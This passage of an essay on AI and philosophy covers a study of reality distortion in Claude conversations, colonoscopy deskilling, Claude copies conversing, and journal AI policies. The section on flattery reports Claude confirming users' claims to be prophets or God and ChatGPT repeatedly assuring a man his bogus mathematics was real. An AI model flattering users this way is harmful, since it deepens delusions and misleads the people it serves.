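Anthropic was studying its own product, Claude. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, Claude models did the rating, and outsiders cannot read the conversations. But the results do not make the company look good, and the team published its rating instructions so that others could apply them to other chatbots.

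Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This measure is lenient, because a rater that called everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". False alarms also matter when severe cases are so rare. A rater that marked one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe would produce a rate of 0.05% even if there were no severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

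Another limit of the study, for philosophy, is that the rater can record a distorted belief only if it knows the belief is false. It can recognise that a user's neighbours are probably not working for an intelligence agency, but it cannot recognise a mistaken belief about free will. If Claude had persuaded thousands of people to adopt such a belief that week, the figures would be the same. The category for value judgements is more useful here because it depends on who makes the judgement, not on whether the judgement is correct.

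Nobody seems to have published a count of how often people ask chatbots about God, free will or the nature of right and wrong. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic economists, found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but it had no separate category for philosophy or religion. The number of people who ask such questions is probably large, even if they are a tiny share of users. Sharma and colleagues cite over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so if one in a thousand asked such a question each week, that would be over 800,000 people.

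### Endoscopists who worked with AI

Vallor based her warning about the loss of moral skill on what machines had done to skills at work. The best-known recent evidence of such effects comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and numerous trials have shown that this helps doctors find more adenomas, according to Scimex, a science news service for journalists.

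Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly use AI perform without it. The study covered four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 (Reiss, *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*). HMP Global Learning Network reports that before then, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the true effect could be slight or very large.

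Budzyń and colleagues compared different patients at different times, so a lower detection rate could mean that the doctors missed more adenomas or that the later patients had fewer. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times higher in patients aged 60 or over. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with 31% lower odds. But they couldn't rule out every other change at the centres over those months, and they called for more research.

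The doctors may not have lost any skill, either. People who are used to working with AI might just pay less attention to the screen when it is switched off, and recover within a few days. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a reassuring signal. So it is not yet clear that AI deskills endoscopists, let alone people who do very different work.

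Finding an adenoma during a colonoscopy is a perceptual skill. A doctor has seconds to notice a slightly raised patch of tissue, does this many times a week, and learns from the laboratory what the patch was. A philosopher may spend months on one argument and never learn whether her conclusion was right. Most of her work, such as inventing a hypothetical case or deciding which principle to give up, has no counterpart in colonoscopy.

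Philosophy most resembles endoscopy in its reliance on noticing. An experienced reader of philosophy often senses that a step in an argument is wrong before she can say why, a skill she probably acquired through practice. If an AI always pointed out the bad step first, she might stop looking, as the endoscopists may have. In both cases, people don't notice what they have missed. A hospital can discover a decline by comparing detection rates, but a philosophy department can't make a similar comparison because it has no record of the objections nobody thought of.

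### Models talking to each other

People usually choose the subject when they talk to a chatbot, but Anthropic also let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with no task. It described the results in May 2025 in the model's system card, the testing report that a developer publishes with a new model. The copies nearly always turned to philosophy, especially consciousness and their own existence. Many conversations went on to gratitude, cosmic unity and other spiritual themes, and some ended in strings of emoji or near silence. Anthropic said it had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

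The pattern is well documented, because it recurred in many such conversations that Anthropic ran, but its meaning is less clear. The model had learned from a great deal of human writing about machines that wonder if they are conscious, and developers had then trained it to be warm, curious and agreeable. With no user to change the subject, a small tendency can grow quickly. If each reply contained 5% more about consciousness than the one before, the thirtieth would contain about four times as much as the first (1.05²⁹ ≈ 4.1).

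These conversations are poor evidence that models can make progress in philosophy. Two copies of one model have the same blind spots, so each is likely to accept what the other says instead of raising the objections that a good philosophical conversation needs. Their agreement is therefore even weaker evidence than the agreement between different models discussed earlier.

### Flattery and false discoveries

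A person and a chatbot can drift in a similar way. Sharma and colleagues found that in conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on. Typically, the user made a claim, Claude endorsed it and the user built on the endorsement. In one group of severe cases, people said they were prophets, chosen ones or God. Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy", and did not suggest that they talk to a professional.

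The same thing can happen to someone who thinks he has solved an intellectual problem. In August 2025 The New York Times reported on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, after reviewing the transcript of his conversations with ChatGPT. Brooks had asked it a simple question about pi. Over the next three weeks, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption used on the internet. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT if he was deluded, and it assured him that he was not. He finally took the theory to Google's Gemini, which told him that it was almost certainly not real.

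One case can't show how often this happens, but the transcript makes it much better evidence than a rumour. The case also suggests that it is useful to show the idea to a different model, in a conversation that doesn't already contain weeks of praise for it. This worked for Brooks partly because mathematics can be checked. A second model's criticism would be less likely to settle the matter for someone who believed he had solved the problem of free will.

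Companies can cause such flattery by accident. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. It said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra source of reward, and that this may have weakened the training that had kept flattery in check.

Academics also say that strangers send them theories of consciousness or the universe written with a chatbot's help. These accounts are anecdotal. Philosophers and physicists received similar letters long before chatbots, and nobody seems to have measured whether they get more now.

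### Archives and journals

The people who run philosophy archives are better placed to notice a change, because they see every submission. PhilSci-Archive, a free online collection of papers in the philosophy of science, reports a "sharp increase in junk submissions" since language models became easily available. It gives no figures, so we have only the moderators' impression, but they thought the problem serious enough to change the rules. Since autumn 2025, anyone submitting a paper has had to be an academic or graduate student, already have work in the archive, or be endorsed by an existing author.

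This rule depends on who the author is, which is easier to check than whether an AI wrote the paper. It will keep out a lot of junk, but also amateurs with good ideas who know nobody to endorse their work. Detection software could also be unfair. A reader commenting on Daily Nous' *AI Generated Content and Academic Journals* (2024) argues that it would wrongly accuse some groups, such as people writing in a second language, more often than others, and that it can't give concrete proof that a model wrote the text.

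Archives in other fields have had similar trouble. Cohen (2026), who directs the social science archive SocArXiv, says it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to ease the pressure on its moderators while they wrote a policy. The pause applied to papers on that subject whether a person or an AI had written them.

Philosophy journals have mostly had to decide what authors may do with AI. *Ethics*, a leading journal in moral philosophy, published its rules in late 2025, and Daily Nous reproduced them in *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025). An AI cannot be an author or co-author because it can't take responsibility for a paper's claims and arguments. Presenting an AI's sentences, or a list of objections it came up with, as one's own counts as plagiarism. Authors who use AI-generated content must say so, and may have to find out who first made the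 point. Referees may not base their assessments on an AI's summary. The editors may ban people who break the rules.

In the discussion that followed, the journal's editor, Douglas Portmore, said that authors may still use AI to edit their own prose. Other philosophers thought the rules were too strict. Fritz Allhoff argued that citing the AI should usually be enough, since human philosophers also get ideas from conversations they have forgotten. He added that an author can ask ChatGPT where an objection came from and then look up the source. Daniel Weltman doubted that a model's account of where its ideas came from would be accurate.

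These rules are about honesty and responsibility, so a paper can break them and still be right. In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt imagine a referee who is about to recommend a superb article when she learns that an AI wrote all of it. They argue that she should still recommend it. That seems correct if a journal's only purpose is to publish good arguments. But *Ethics* has another purpose too. Its editors state in their policy that they value human creativity and may, other things being equal, prefer work whose ideas originate with the author.

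Martin Peterson, another philosopher in the discussion, raised a harder case, in which a philosopher can solve an important moral problem only by having an AI check an argument too complex for any human to grasp in every detail. Portmore confirmed that *Ethics* would not accept the paper if she listed the AI as a co-author. She could submit it under her own name and disclose the AI's part, but she would be taking full responsibility for an argument that she could not follow.
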